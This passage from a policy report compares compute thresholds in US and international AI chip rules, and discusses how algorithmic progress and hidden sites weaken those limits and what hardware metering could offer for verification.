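| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 50,000 to 100,000 | Over 100 Gbit/s, required | Never |
| Proposed reporting rule, 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | Over 300 Gbit/s, required | Probably if data-centre networking of that speed joins them |
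| Draft international agreement, 2025 | 16, by speed or memory | Over 25 Gbit/s, one of three tests | If they pass the speed test or run workloads together |
| American data-centre rule, 2026 | About 760 | None | If they operate as a unified whole |

Limits on total computing power also have weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, by about a factor of three each year in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. On that trend, a threshold of 760 H100s would have to fall to about 84 within two years to restrict the same capability. Smaller thresholds are also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that finding a hidden site with 10,000 chips would be relatively easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The American rule depends less on finding hidden sites because it requires exporters and data-centre operators to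 check their customers, but it works only if they check honestly and can identify those customers.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes secure hardware functions that would let a developer prove how much computation a training run used and how the cluster was set up. The H100 already has counters for its operations and NVLink traffic, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

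Even with perfect counters, officials would need to know which chips had worked on the same model before they could add up the results. Link speed was a convenient shortcut for determining this. The Bureau's January 2026 policy on exports to China mostly avoids the question by capping the total computing capacity that exporters can send. That total is the same however buyers connect their chips, but officials cannot tell from it whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model.
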